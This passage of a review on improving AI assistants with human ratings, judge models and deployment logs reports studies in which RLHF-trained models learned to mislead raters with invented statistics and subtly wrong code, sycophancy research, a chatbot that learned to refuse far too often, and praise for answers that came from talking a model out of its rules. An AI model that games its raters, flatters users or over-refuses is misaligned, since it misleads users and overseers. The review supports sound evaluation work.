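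SIPDO's strict test suits facts better than opinions. The rail company could reject any new prompt that gets the 30-minute rule wrong on a stored question, but requiring a prompt to satisfy all ten ratings wouldn't work, because passengers gave an explained refusal both a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. A search for such a prompt would end up adding instructions to treat a 15-minute delay differently from a 28-minute one, when the ratings differed only because of which passengers happened to click.

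### Methods that start from human judgements

*Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (2023), or BPO, uses people's preferences to learn how to rewrite the user's question instead of the operator's instructions. To create the training data, a language model took a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and revised the prompt to produce answers more like the preferred one. A second model then learned from pairs of original and revised prompts to do the rewriting by itself. Once trained, it rewrites each question before the assistant receives it.

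BPO raised ChatGPT's win rate against its own unassisted answers by 22%, and GPT-4's by 10%. Models using BPO could also outperform the same models trained with PPO or DPO, and combining BPO with either method improved results further. Since the rewriter doesn't need access to the assistant's weights, a company can use it with a model it rents. However, the rewriter learns by comparing two answers to the same prompt, so it is poorly suited to a log of thumbs ratings. A rewriter trained on passengers' preferences could also learn to turn "Am I owed a refund?" into a question that encourages the assistant to say yes.

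BPO relies on preferences that people have already given. A developer who has none must ask people to judge candidate prompts, which soon becomes expensive. Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback, a method from 2024, has a person choose the better of two answers, each produced with a different prompt. It then picks the next two prompts to compare, favouring those that look promising or have had few comparisons. PLHF, from 2025, uses a small set of human ratings to build an automatic evaluator, which scores later candidates without further help from people.

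Choosing comparisons well can save many ratings. Successive rejects, one of the selection rules that Pryzant and colleagues considered for their automatic scores, can also be applied to human ratings. Suppose the rail company has 20 candidate prompts and can collect 500 ratings. Dividing them equally gives each prompt 25. Successive rejects instead collects eight ratings for every prompt, drops the one with the lowest score, collects a few more for each remaining prompt, and repeats until two are left. Those two end up with 78 ratings each, which cuts the standard error for a prompt that pleases 70% of people from 9 percentage points to 5. However, a good prompt can be dropped early if it happens to get a run of bad ratings.

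### Grading answers that nobody has rated

Most developers use a judge model to rate new answers and fit it to a smaller number of human ratings, rather than asking people to rate every batch. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) describes a procedure in which a subject expert first marks a set of answers as pass or fail. About 20% of the set supplies clear examples for the judge's instructions. The developer runs the judge on another 40%, looks at the answers on which it and the expert disagree, and revises the judge's instructions. The developer should then test the judge on the final 40% only once.

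Overall agreement with the expert is a misleading measure of a judge, because most answers from a working assistant are good. If the expert passes 95% of them, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 95% of the time and never finds a fault. OpenAI therefore recommends measuring agreement separately on the answers the expert failed and the answers the expert passed. A judge that passes everything scores 0% on the first group and 100% on the second.

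These figures also don't depend on how common failures are, so a developer can add extra failures to the collection, which is often necessary. If an expert marks 500 answers and 25 of them fail, the final 40% will contain about ten failures, and each one changes the judge's success rate on them by 10 points.

The two figures also allow a correction. Let g be the true share of good answers under some prompt, t the share of good answers that the judge passes, and f the share of bad answers that it fails. The judge's overall pass rate is then

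g × t + (1 − g) × (1 − f)

With t = 0.95 and f = 0.6, a prompt whose answers are 70% good gets a pass rate of 78.5%. A developer who knows t and f can calculate the share of good answers from the pass rate by subtracting 1 − f and dividing the result by t + f − 1. Here, that gives (0.785 − 0.4) / 0.55 = 0.7.

The correction fails if t or f changes with the prompt, which prompt optimisation makes likely. Suppose the rail company fits its judge to answers written under the original prompt, where most of the faults were wrongful refusals and very few were false promises. The judge catches 60% of wrongful refusals but only 5% of false promises. The prompt with the useful edit gives only correct answers, and the judge passes 95% of them. The prompt with the harmful edit gives 40% correct answers and 60% false promises, but the judge passes 95% of both, so the two prompts get the same score. A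 longer search would make this worse, because any prompt that leads to faults the judge misses has a good chance of surviving. Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn similarly warn that a judge with vague criteria will pull the prompt towards its own biases.

The remedy is to have the expert mark a fresh sample of answers from each leading candidate prompt before the company adopts it, and to add those marks to the collection. The choice of whose marks to train the judge on matters just as much, because a judge fitted to passengers' ratings would also score answers with the false promise higher.

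Even one careful expert's marks can be inconsistent, because people often work out what they want from an assistant while they are grading it. Shreya Shankar and colleagues named this effect criteria drift in 2024 after studying developers who graded model outputs. Suppose a fares specialist passes six bare refusals, then reads one that mentions the complaints procedure and realises that every refusal should do so. The specialist then fails the bare refusals among the next 24 answers. A judge that applied the specialist's final standard to all 30 answers would match only 24 of the marks, or 80%, and the developer might spend time correcting it when it was already right.

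In OpenAI's procedure for studying failures, an expert reads about 50 failing answers and describes each fault in plain words, without trying to fit it into a category. For an assistant that rents out flats, the notes might record a viewing time that wasn't available, an old appointment left in place after rescheduling, and a broken link to a floor plan. The expert then groups the notes, here into scheduling and formatting, and counts those in each group. Once the categories have settled, the expert can mark the early answers again, so that all the marks the judge learns from follow the same standard.

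### OpenAI's own optimiser

OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* describes a tool on the company's website that offered much of this loop. The developer supplied at least three rows of data, each with a response and a human annotation or grader result. A grader is an automatic check, such as an exact comparison with the correct text, a short program or a score from a judge model. The tool used the Good/Bad ratings, written critiques and grader results to write a new prompt. The developer could then test the prompt, rate its answers and run the tool again. OpenAI warned that a new prompt could do worse than the original on particular inputs and told developers to review it before use.

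The tool could start with three rows, but that gave it little basis for choosing which instruction to write. In the rail example, even ten ratings were still consistent with two theories. The evaluation guide recommended about 50 rows.

*Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the critiques contributed, using the example of an assistant that summarises documents for drug regulators. One summary has a Good rating and a comment asking for the headers to be removed. Another has a Bad rating and a comment that praises the information but asks for bullet points. Each comment could go into the prompt almost unaltered, but nobody could tell from the ratings alone what to change.

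Kwatra and colleagues suggest that developers can stop once more than 80% of outputs receive positive feedback, once new rounds bring little improvement, or once they have dealt with every known fault. The 80% mark is hard to verify with few ratings. If nine out of ten answers get a thumbs-up, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. The mark can also be the wrong target. In the rail example, the useful edit pleased 60% of passengers, and a prompt that keeps the assistant honest may never please 80% while most of them are asking for money they aren't owed. A team that kept editing until it reached 80% would push the assistant towards making false promises.

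The guide recommends human feedback for pilots and live systems, where experts use the tool on real work, and a judge model for quick rounds during development. Its fully automatic version tries new prompts until a combined score passes a threshold such as 0.8, and alerts an engineer if it hasn't succeeded after a set number of attempts, such as ten. The score combines a judge model with three simpler checks: whether a summary keeps the names of chemicals, whether it is about 100 words long, and how closely it resembles its source.

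OpenAI's *Deprecations* says the company announced in June 2026 that it would retire the platform behind the optimiser. Existing evaluations were to become read-only on 31 October, and the platform was to shut down on 30 November. On 1 December, the day after the planned shutdown, *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) still described it as scheduled. The optimiser has therefore probably gone, but this is not confirmed. Gonzales warns developers that a test that never ran can be harder to notice than one that failed, particularly if their release process approves a new version without it.

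In its guide to switching, OpenAI (2026) recommends Promptfoo for testing. This open-source program keeps test questions and scoring rules in a file alongside a developer's own code. Developers have to rebuild their graders in Promptfoo, and OpenAI tells them to validate any judge model again before relying on it. To rewrite prompts automatically, they can use GEPA, which has public code and which Kwatra and colleagues also included in their guide.

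### Choosing between a new prompt and fine-tuning

Improving a prompt can take far less data than fine-tuning a model. ProTeGi used 50 development examples, while the comparison of KTO, BCO and DPO on annotators' scores used 14,442 rated answers. A prompt needs less data because it draws on abilities the model already has. The rail assistant can already explain a rule politely, so one sentence in the prompt can make it do so for every passenger.

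For the same reason, a prompt can't supply an ability that the model lacks. One of Maniar and Fu-Hinthorn's tasks required answers to maths problems in a language that depended on the topic, such as German for cooking. Some searches found this hidden rule and added it to the prompt, but GPT-4o mini still never got more than 65% of the problems right, largely because it made reasoning errors. Fine-tuning can sometimes improve the model's reasoning. But GEPA's lead over GRPO shows that training doesn't always work better than improving the prompt, and BPO's results suggest that combining the two can work better than either alone.

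Fine-tuning and prompt optimization can both overfit, but the signs of overfitting are readable in a prompt. In one of GEPA's experiments, the starting instruction for writing a search query was a single sentence. The final version ran to several sections, and one of its examples told the model to look up the population of the Madeira archipelago when a document covered only a small parish. A reader can see that this example came from a particular training question and delete it if it does harm, which isn't possible with fine-tuned weights.

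However, the company needs to check the answers the new prompt produces for passengers with short delays, because reading the prompt isn't enough to show what it will do. Staff who would reject "Avoid refusing refunds" might still approve "Always leave the passenger confident that we will put things right", which could lead to the same false promises.

A prompt change is also easier to reverse than fine-tuning, because the company can restore the old text from its records. It can undo fine-tuning only by going back to a saved copy of the earlier model, which also removes any good changes from the same training run. The company can reuse a prompt with a different model, though it should test the prompt again there.

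Customers who rent their models may not be able to choose between fine-tuning and improving prompts. OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting them from active existing customers on 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running only until OpenAI retires the base models.

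## Studies comparing expert and non-expert raters

The rail company's log records which answers passengers liked but not which were correct. Researchers can record both by having experts or a program check the same answers that other people rate. They can then measure how often people approve of wrong answers and investigate why.

### Agreement depends on the question

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* reports how beginner, advanced and expert evaluators judged physicians' and ChatGPT's answers to real questions about drug treatment. Evaluators at every level preferred the physician's answer in at least 97% of 70 cases. Their agreement was 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement on whether an answer contained false information was only 0.49. Beginners reported errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, advanced evaluators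 in 33% and experts in 56%. Experts reported errors in 17% of the physicians' answers and beginners in 6%. So the beginners could tell which answer was better when the gap was wide, but they missed most of the errors that experts found in the physicians' answers.

Some faults are hard to see even when raters look for them. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. It answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a friend, and as a therapist. The researchers scored the replies for soothing, reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsing (agreeing with the user about what happened and who was to blame). Ninety-four American adults rated 90 of the replies, and two clinically trained annotators rated 60 of those. The table shows agreement on a scale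 similar to alpha, but the figures for pairs of lay raters use a slightly different statistic.

| Who is compared | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two lay raters | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Two experts | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Lay average and expert average | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Judge models and expert average | 0.67–0.72 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.63–0.65 |

Both experts saw a form of endorsement in 30 cases, but a majority of the lay raters noticed it in only 18 of them. The friend persona endorsed users' views more than the therapist persona did, yet lay raters found the two about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). A developer who compared the personas by these helpfulness ratings would not learn that the friend persona agrees with users more.

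The experts' agreement with each other on endorsement was poor, and with so few replies its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) also found disagreement among physicians judging whether chatbot answers met set medical criteria. Its statistical model left 81.8% of the variation in disagreement unexplained. In 94.1% of cases only two physicians had graded the answer, so most disagreements were one-to-one ties. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of the disagreement comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

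### Confident and fluent answers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 and another to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, and much more than factual errors did.

They then used hidden system prompts to make models sound cautious or authoritative, and checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers, excluding refusals, that each group marked as factually wrong.

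| Tone of the answers | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| No instruction | 4.3 | 20.3 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 |

Crowdworkers reported errors about three times as often in cautious answers as in authoritative ones, whereas the researchers found about half as many errors in the cautious answers as in the authoritative ones. The crowdworkers had been instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The exact error rates are uncertain because the researchers checked only about 60 answers of each kind and acknowledge that their own judgments may be biased. Still, the crowdworkers reported errors so much less often than the researchers did that they must have missed many.

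Crowdworkers' judgement of one quality also affected their judgement of others. Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written to a different question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but also marked them as less factual, even though an irrelevant answer can be factually correct. They also preferred longer answers, until the text became repetitive. Some of that preference may be justified, since *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, a systematic review, found that patients often appreciated the extra detail in AI answers. Length and decoration can still distort a reward model's scores, and Meta filters its training pairs by how much the two answers differ in length and number of emojis.

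In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians judged 44% of a language model's answers to 150 questions from a telemedicine site to be low in accuracy. Lay participants then rated a selection of these answers along with answers from the site's doctors, without knowing who had written which. They considered the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' and were about as willing to follow them. The answers being compared had similar word counts, so length can't explain the results.

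The low-accuracy group included answers that three physicians had marked "maybe" and one had marked "yes", so not all of them were plainly wrong. The doctors' answers were also easy to match on presentation, since some contained typing errors and participants found the AI's answers easier to understand. The study used an early model, and current models make fewer mistakes. However, participants could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers and were just as confident when they guessed wrong, which suggests that developers cannot use raters' confidence to decide which ratings to trust.

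### Answers that agree with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether people prefer sycophantic answers. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers had chosen the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the paired answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworkers' choices. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%. Agreement with the user's views consistently had one of the strongest effects, but the crowdworkers also favored truthful answers.

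Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization* and, unlike the earlier analysis, distinguished sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. They used a judge model to assess both the user's claim and how far each answer agreed with it. The judge matched the majority view of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 test items. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

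| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless. The exception in the table is Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions. The crowdworkers behind HH-RLHF only imagined being the user, and the annotators for Community Alignment came from five countries and took part in a study of diverse values. This pattern fits the conjecture of Shapira and colleagues that raters favour agreement most when the prompt is their own. It doesn't prove the conjecture, because the datasets also differ in their questions and models. On contested factual claims, Chatbot Arena also showed slightly less of the bias than HH-RLHF. But users who give thumbs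 ratings are also judging answers to their own questions, so a company that collects these ratings should expect a result closer to Chatbot Arena's, the less favourable one.

Wording affects whether people accept a correction. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and had a model produce persuasive answers that agreed with them. A reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive answers above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained why the user was wrong above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the persuasive answer higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They could not look anything up, but the researchers expected them to judge more reliably than users because they had not stated the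 false belief themselves.

### Approval of wrong answers before and after training

The studies above hold the model fixed. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked how training a model to win approval affects its raters. They used two tasks with known correct answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

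The raters had relevant experience. For the stories, the researchers hired 35 native English speakers with experience in reading and answering questions, and gave them the story and three minutes per answer. For the programs, they hired ten students with Python experience and gave them ten minutes, during which they could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. Reinforcement learning with three different rewards barely improved the models' accuracy.

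| Task and reward used in training | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model from people's judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, reward model from Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Before the model was trained, the story raters were wrong slightly less than half the time, little better than guessing. This is unsurprising, since a story runs to about 5,000 tokens and they had three minutes. After the model was trained with the first reward, the raters were wrong more than half the time, so the trained model's arguments were leading them to the wrong choice.

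The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become lazier. But the trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the programmers wrote. In the stories task, the model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The programmers' verdicts correlated more closely with each other (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49), because the programmers tended to rely on the same few simple tests.

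In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code for the stories task. The reward model never received the story, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. The model being trained received a story cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model, training on the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only this setting and did not repeat the study with human raters. They also found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is part of realistic human evaluation.

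The raters did approve those wrong answers at those rates, but the critique undermines the claim that ordinary training produces such answers, and the sizes in the table should not be taken as typical. Still, a reward that ignores the evidence is more realistic for thumbs ratings than for reading tests, because passengers seldom know the refund rules when they rate an answer. Chandna and colleagues themselves distinguish annotators' feedback from users' feedback, and accept that optimising for users' feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

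### Meta's test of single and unanimous labels

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's social chatbots, tested whether it helps to have several people judge the same answers. Three annotators independently chose the more engaging answer in each pair. The researchers then trained reward models on three versions of the data: only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, every label including the conflicting ones, and one randomly chosen label per pair. The table shows how often a reward model that scored each answer separately gave the higher score to the annotators' choice.

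| Training labels | Accuracy on single labels (%) | Accuracy on unanimous labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training on this data | 59.0 | 66.8 |
| Unanimous only | 59.0 | 70.9 |
| All three | 58.9 | 70.6 |
| One at random | 60.2 | 71.0 |

Training on one label per pair worked as well as training on unanimous labels, at a third of the annotation cost. A second kind of reward model, which took both answers as input together, gave similar results. But testing on single labels would have suggested that training achieved almost nothing. When annotators split two to one, even a model that always picks the majority's choice matches a randomly chosen annotator only two-thirds of the time, which hides real improvement. Unanimous pairs are probably also easier to judge, so results on them overstate accuracy on ordinary conversations.

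The result suits thumbs ratings, since usually only one user rates each answer. However, the target was how engaging an answer is, and the annotators' opinions define success on that measure. Nie and colleagues warn that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

### Whose judgement should count

Experts are an imperfect standard. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three of the authors each made 1,050 judgements of supportive conversations. They disagreed for good reasons often enough that the paper advises against treating expert labels as the truth. It instead compares how well models and crowds agree with experts to how well experts agree with one another. Experts can also be swayed by irrelevant facts. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, experts rated AI answers higher when they did not know the source.

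Users can also value something that an expert's criteria leave out. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), people in urban India compared two medical chatbots, Verity and Max. A slight majority (54%) preferred Max, but the difference was not statistically significant. One participant objected to Verity's advice to rest: "We can take rest by ourselves." Several said that a consultation without a prescription had no value. An expert who marked only medical accuracy would miss these objections, and a patient who dismisses the advice to rest may not follow it.

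The objection is strong evidence about how to present the advice, but not that the patient needs medicine. Similarly, users can judge most answers for clarity, tone and anything they can test themselves, but on drug interactions or hidden bugs, a lay thumbs-up mostly shows that the answer was convincing. Neither a thumbs-up nor a single expert's verdict can settle how far a chatbot should side with someone who is venting. Chi and colleagues note that endorsement can be right when someone has treated the user unfairly, and neither rating establishes whether that happened.

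### Remedies with measured benefits

Using several raters makes results more stable. In the study of emotional support, the average lay rating agreed with the experts far better than the low agreement between individuals would suggest. The number of raters needed depends on the question. By the standard formula for averaging independent raters, a reliability of 0.8 would take about 11 lay raters for soothing and 46 for endorsement. Adding raters would not remove any blind spot they share.

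Screening questions catch inattentive raters, but inattention was seldom the problem in these studies. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers scored the mismatched answers lower more than 97% of the time, yet they reported factual errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. Asking crowdworkers to check for specific errors before giving an overall score helped somewhat more, because the score then reflected those errors more closely. But this only makes raters give more weight to the errors they notice.

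Experts who review a sample of rated answers find errors that the ratings miss. Suppose a fares specialist at the rail company checks 300 randomly chosen answers with a thumbs-up and finds 24 that break the refund rules. The company can then estimate that about 8% of all its answers with a thumbs-up are wrong, give or take 3 percentage points, and can remove similar answers before training. The specialist should also check a sample of answers with a thumbs-down.

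Better labels can also change the trained model. When Wen and colleagues based rewards on known correct answers instead of raters' approval, training made the models more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled raters far less often.

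## What records of deployed systems show

Users of deployed assistants rarely rate answers. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, examined nine weeks of logs from Cider Chat, a coding assistant for Google's own developers. The 372 developers in their sample sent it about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6%. In a programming course where students could mark automatic comments on their code as Good or Poor, *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) reports only 45 votes, 31 of them Poor. By contrast, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 563,612 ratings of Anthropic's Claude and found that about 80% were thumbs-up.

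Satisfied students may not have clicked, so these shares don't show that Claude's answers were better than the course's comments. Meta's records of its chatbot BlenderBot 3 are more informative because they also include judgements of unrated messages.

### Who rated BlenderBot 3, and why

In August 2022 Meta let adults in the United States chat with BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter model that could search the internet. Users could rate any of its messages thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs-down. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 conversations from the first three and a half months. They also released the data, which remains the main public record of thumbs ratings from real users.

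About 31% of users rated at least one message, and 19% of conversations contained a rating. Users liked about 2.3% of the chatbot's messages and disliked about 2.2%. They called 47% of the disliked messages nonsensical, 39% off topic and 5% inappropriate, and chose "other" for 9%. Three crowdworkers then judged each message in samples of rated and unrated messages.

| Users' reaction | Messages crowdworkers judged good (%) |
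|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 89.7 |
| None | 82.5 |
| Thumbs-down, other | 70.5 |
| Thumbs-down, nonsensical | 53.2 |
| Thumbs-down, inappropriate | 45.8 |
| Thumbs-down, off topic | 38.4 |

A thumbs-up gives little information about a message here, since most messages were good anyway. A thumbs-down is more informative, even though crowdworkers found nothing wrong with about half of the disliked messages. Some of those dislikes were presumably careless or malicious, but the crowdworkers may also have missed problems because they didn't know what the user had wanted.

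The data also show the selection bias that earlier examples illustrated with invented numbers. Crowdworkers judged 83% of the chatbot's messages good, but only about half of users' ratings were likes. Calculations from the table suggest that users liked about 2% of the messages crowdworkers considered good and disliked 6–7% of the messages crowdworkers considered bad. Bad messages were therefore about three times as likely to be disliked as good messages were to be liked.

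The researchers labelled 26% of conversations adversarial because Meta's safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages in them. Users in these conversations rated messages less often than other users did. Crowdworkers approved of 81% of the messages these users liked, compared with 92% in ordinary conversations, but agreed with dislikes about equally often in both kinds of conversation. Most of the adversarial users still seem to have rated honestly.

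Publicity affected who used the system. Before the release, Meta recruited a small group of users through advertisements, and their conversations were much less hostile than those after it. After the press coverage, many people came to argue about divisive politics or to ask about Meta and its chief executive. Ratings collected in the weeks after a launch may therefore be a poor guide to what later users want.

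### Retraining BlenderBot 3

To clean the ratings, Xu and colleagues trained a classifier on part of the data, used it to predict the rest, and discarded the ratings of users who disagreed with the predictions too often. This raised the accuracy of a reward model from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 labels from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, although users had supplied about four times as many ratings. Combining the two sources gave 89.2%. Crowdworkers had also labelled the test messages, so the test favoured a model trained on crowdworkers' labels.

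The researchers then compared ways of using the logs to train a smaller version of the chatbot, with 3 billion weights. They trained it to imitate the good messages and used a method called Cringe loss on the bad ones. Cringe loss makes each token of a bad message less probable relative to another token to which the model assigns a high probability at that point.

| Training data added | Replies the reward model scored good (%) | Word overlap with experts' replies (out of 100) |
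|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 16.5 |
| All the chatbot's logged messages, unlabelled | 84.2 | 16.6 |
| Users' own ratings | 85.1 | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' ratings | 89.5 | 16.8 |
| Labels from a reward model also trained on crowdworkers' labels and safety data | 90.4 | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round on the model's new replies | 94.5 | 17.8 |

Training directly on the ratings brought almost no improvement. The ratings became useful when they were used to train a reward model, which then labelled the other 95% of messages and smoothed out some of the errors. The middle column exaggerates the gain because the same reward model scored the replies and chose most of the training labels. Overlap with expert-written replies rose by only about one point.

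Crowdworkers provided a more independent check on the full-size chatbot. They judged 94.4% of its replies good after three rounds of retraining, up from 85.3%. In 957 public conversations, users liked 3.47% of the new version's messages and 2.12% of the old version's. They disliked 1.40% of the new version's messages and 1.63% of the old version's. If the two versions had equal numbers of conversations of ordinary length, the difference in dislikes is about a dozen messages and could easily be due to chance. The improvements also can't all be attributed to thumbs ratings, because crowdworkers' labels helped train the reward model and the researchers added rules for faults it had missed, such as repeated phrases.

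Retraining on good/bad labels didn't make the smaller chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, 59.8% of its replies passed a safety check, compared with 64.2% before. The researchers raised this to above 99% by adding examples in which the chatbot politely declined to continue. When these examples all used the same refusal, the chatbot learned to decline far too often. They fixed this by varying the wording and training the chatbot not to give those refusals in harmless conversations. The chatbot couldn't have learned when to decline from the thumbs ratings alone, because users called only one message in a thousand inappropriate.

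### Reading the next message instead

Users who don't click a thumbs button often reveal their opinion in their next message. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the sentiment of each message that followed a reply from Cider Chat. About 7% of developers' messages were negative and 1% were positive, together giving 13 times as many signals as the thumbs buttons. The classifier matched the researchers' own labels 75% of the time. Among the 32 replies with both a thumbs rating and a clear sentiment, the two were significantly associated. Like a thumbs rating, sentiment reflects the developer's opinion of an answer, and that opinion may be mistaken.

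Users also give signals without writing anything. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read answers, and used their webcams to track where they looked. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy from 55% to 64%.

The choice of signal affects what a model learns, and a company that counts continued conversation as approval may be rewarding controversial or unfriendly replies. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, trained classifiers on the BlenderBot logs to predict how users would respond to a message, then used them to rerank 20 candidate replies from a chatbot. Favoring replies that users were likely to answer at all raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, and crowdworkers liked the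 chatbot no better than before. Favoring replies likely to get an answer of at least 20 words gave the chatbot a net lead of 12 percentage points in comparisons with the original, but raised the share of unfriendly replies from 9% to 12.5%. Favoring replies likely to get a joyful answer of at least five words gave a similar lead of 9.5 points and halved the share of controversial replies.

### Complaints and praise in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

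Two large public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, have no thumbs ratings for individual answers, so researchers use people's follow-up messages as feedback instead. WildChat contains conversations with OpenAI's GPT models, which people could use for free if they agreed to share what they wrote. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, where many visitors are testing models rather than getting work done.

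Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, had a language model classify 10,000 follow-up messages sampled from WildChat. It labeled 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Most of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, annotated 109 conversations from both logs by hand and found feedback in more than half of users' later messages. The results differ largely because Liu and colleagues counted rephrasing a request or asking for more detail as negative feedback, while Peng and colleagues told their classifier to choose neutral unless the evidence was strong.

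Complaints about correct refusals are rare in these logs. Liu and colleagues found that refusals made up less than 3% of answers and were about equally common among answers that drew complaints and answers that drew praise. Peng and colleagues, whose project produced 186,000 labelled answers, used a language model to check negative feedback and found about 572 complaints about justified refusals.

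Correcting those 572 labels raised how often the reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also made the model worse on harmless questions, which the paper does not discuss. There, the model scored a helpful answer above a refusal 72% of the time, down from 97%. At the rail company, where refusing refunds is routine, complaints of this kind would be a far larger share of the data.

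Praise can also be misleading. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and Liu and colleagues found users congratulating models for answering requests the models should have refused. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised answers came from attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and users gave the praise to encourage it to go further. WildChat was more reassuring in one respect, because praise there tended to follow demanding, well-written requests.

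Liu and colleagues then used KTO to train models on the praised and criticised answers, with mixed results. Training helped Mistral 7B, which started from very low scores. It left Vicuna 7B almost unchanged on MT-Bench, a test with short questions, and lowered its score on the harder WildBench from 26.0 to 21.3 with one log and 24.3 with the other. Inaccurate labels were part of the problem. When the researchers checked their automatic detector against fully annotated conversations, it missed almost two-thirds of the feedback, and about four in ten of the messages it picked out contained none.

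The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each criticised answer using the complaint about it, then trained the two models on the rewritten answers. Compared with training on answers that GPT-4o-mini had written from scratch, this raised scores on MT-Bench in most cases but lowered them on WildBench. A reward model also rated the answers written from scratch higher, even when given the complaint.

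### A dispute about the judges

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the feedback was good but the judging was bad. They inserted four kinds of error into answers to each of 500 difficult questions and asked models to improve the results. One test varied how much the simulated user revealed.

| Feedback given | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash (%) | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B (%) |
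|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 49.2 |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7 | 59.5 |
| What is wrong | 92.8 | 65.9 |
| How to fix it | 95.6 | 80.8 |

The second row, a bare statement that something was wrong, is the closest to a thumbs-down. It provided about a third of the benefit of a full correction. Real thumbs-downs would help less, because every complaint in this test was justified.

The researchers then took the cases where Gemini had fixed the error only with feedback, and asked a stronger model which of Gemini's two answers was better. It chose the corrected answer just 54.6% of the time. Judge models tend to miss errors that similar models can't fix on their own. The feedback had also led Gemini to change the substance of its answers, while its unaided revisions more often changed the style. This is a serious problem for developers who rely on a judge model to decide whether user feedback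 is worth collecting.

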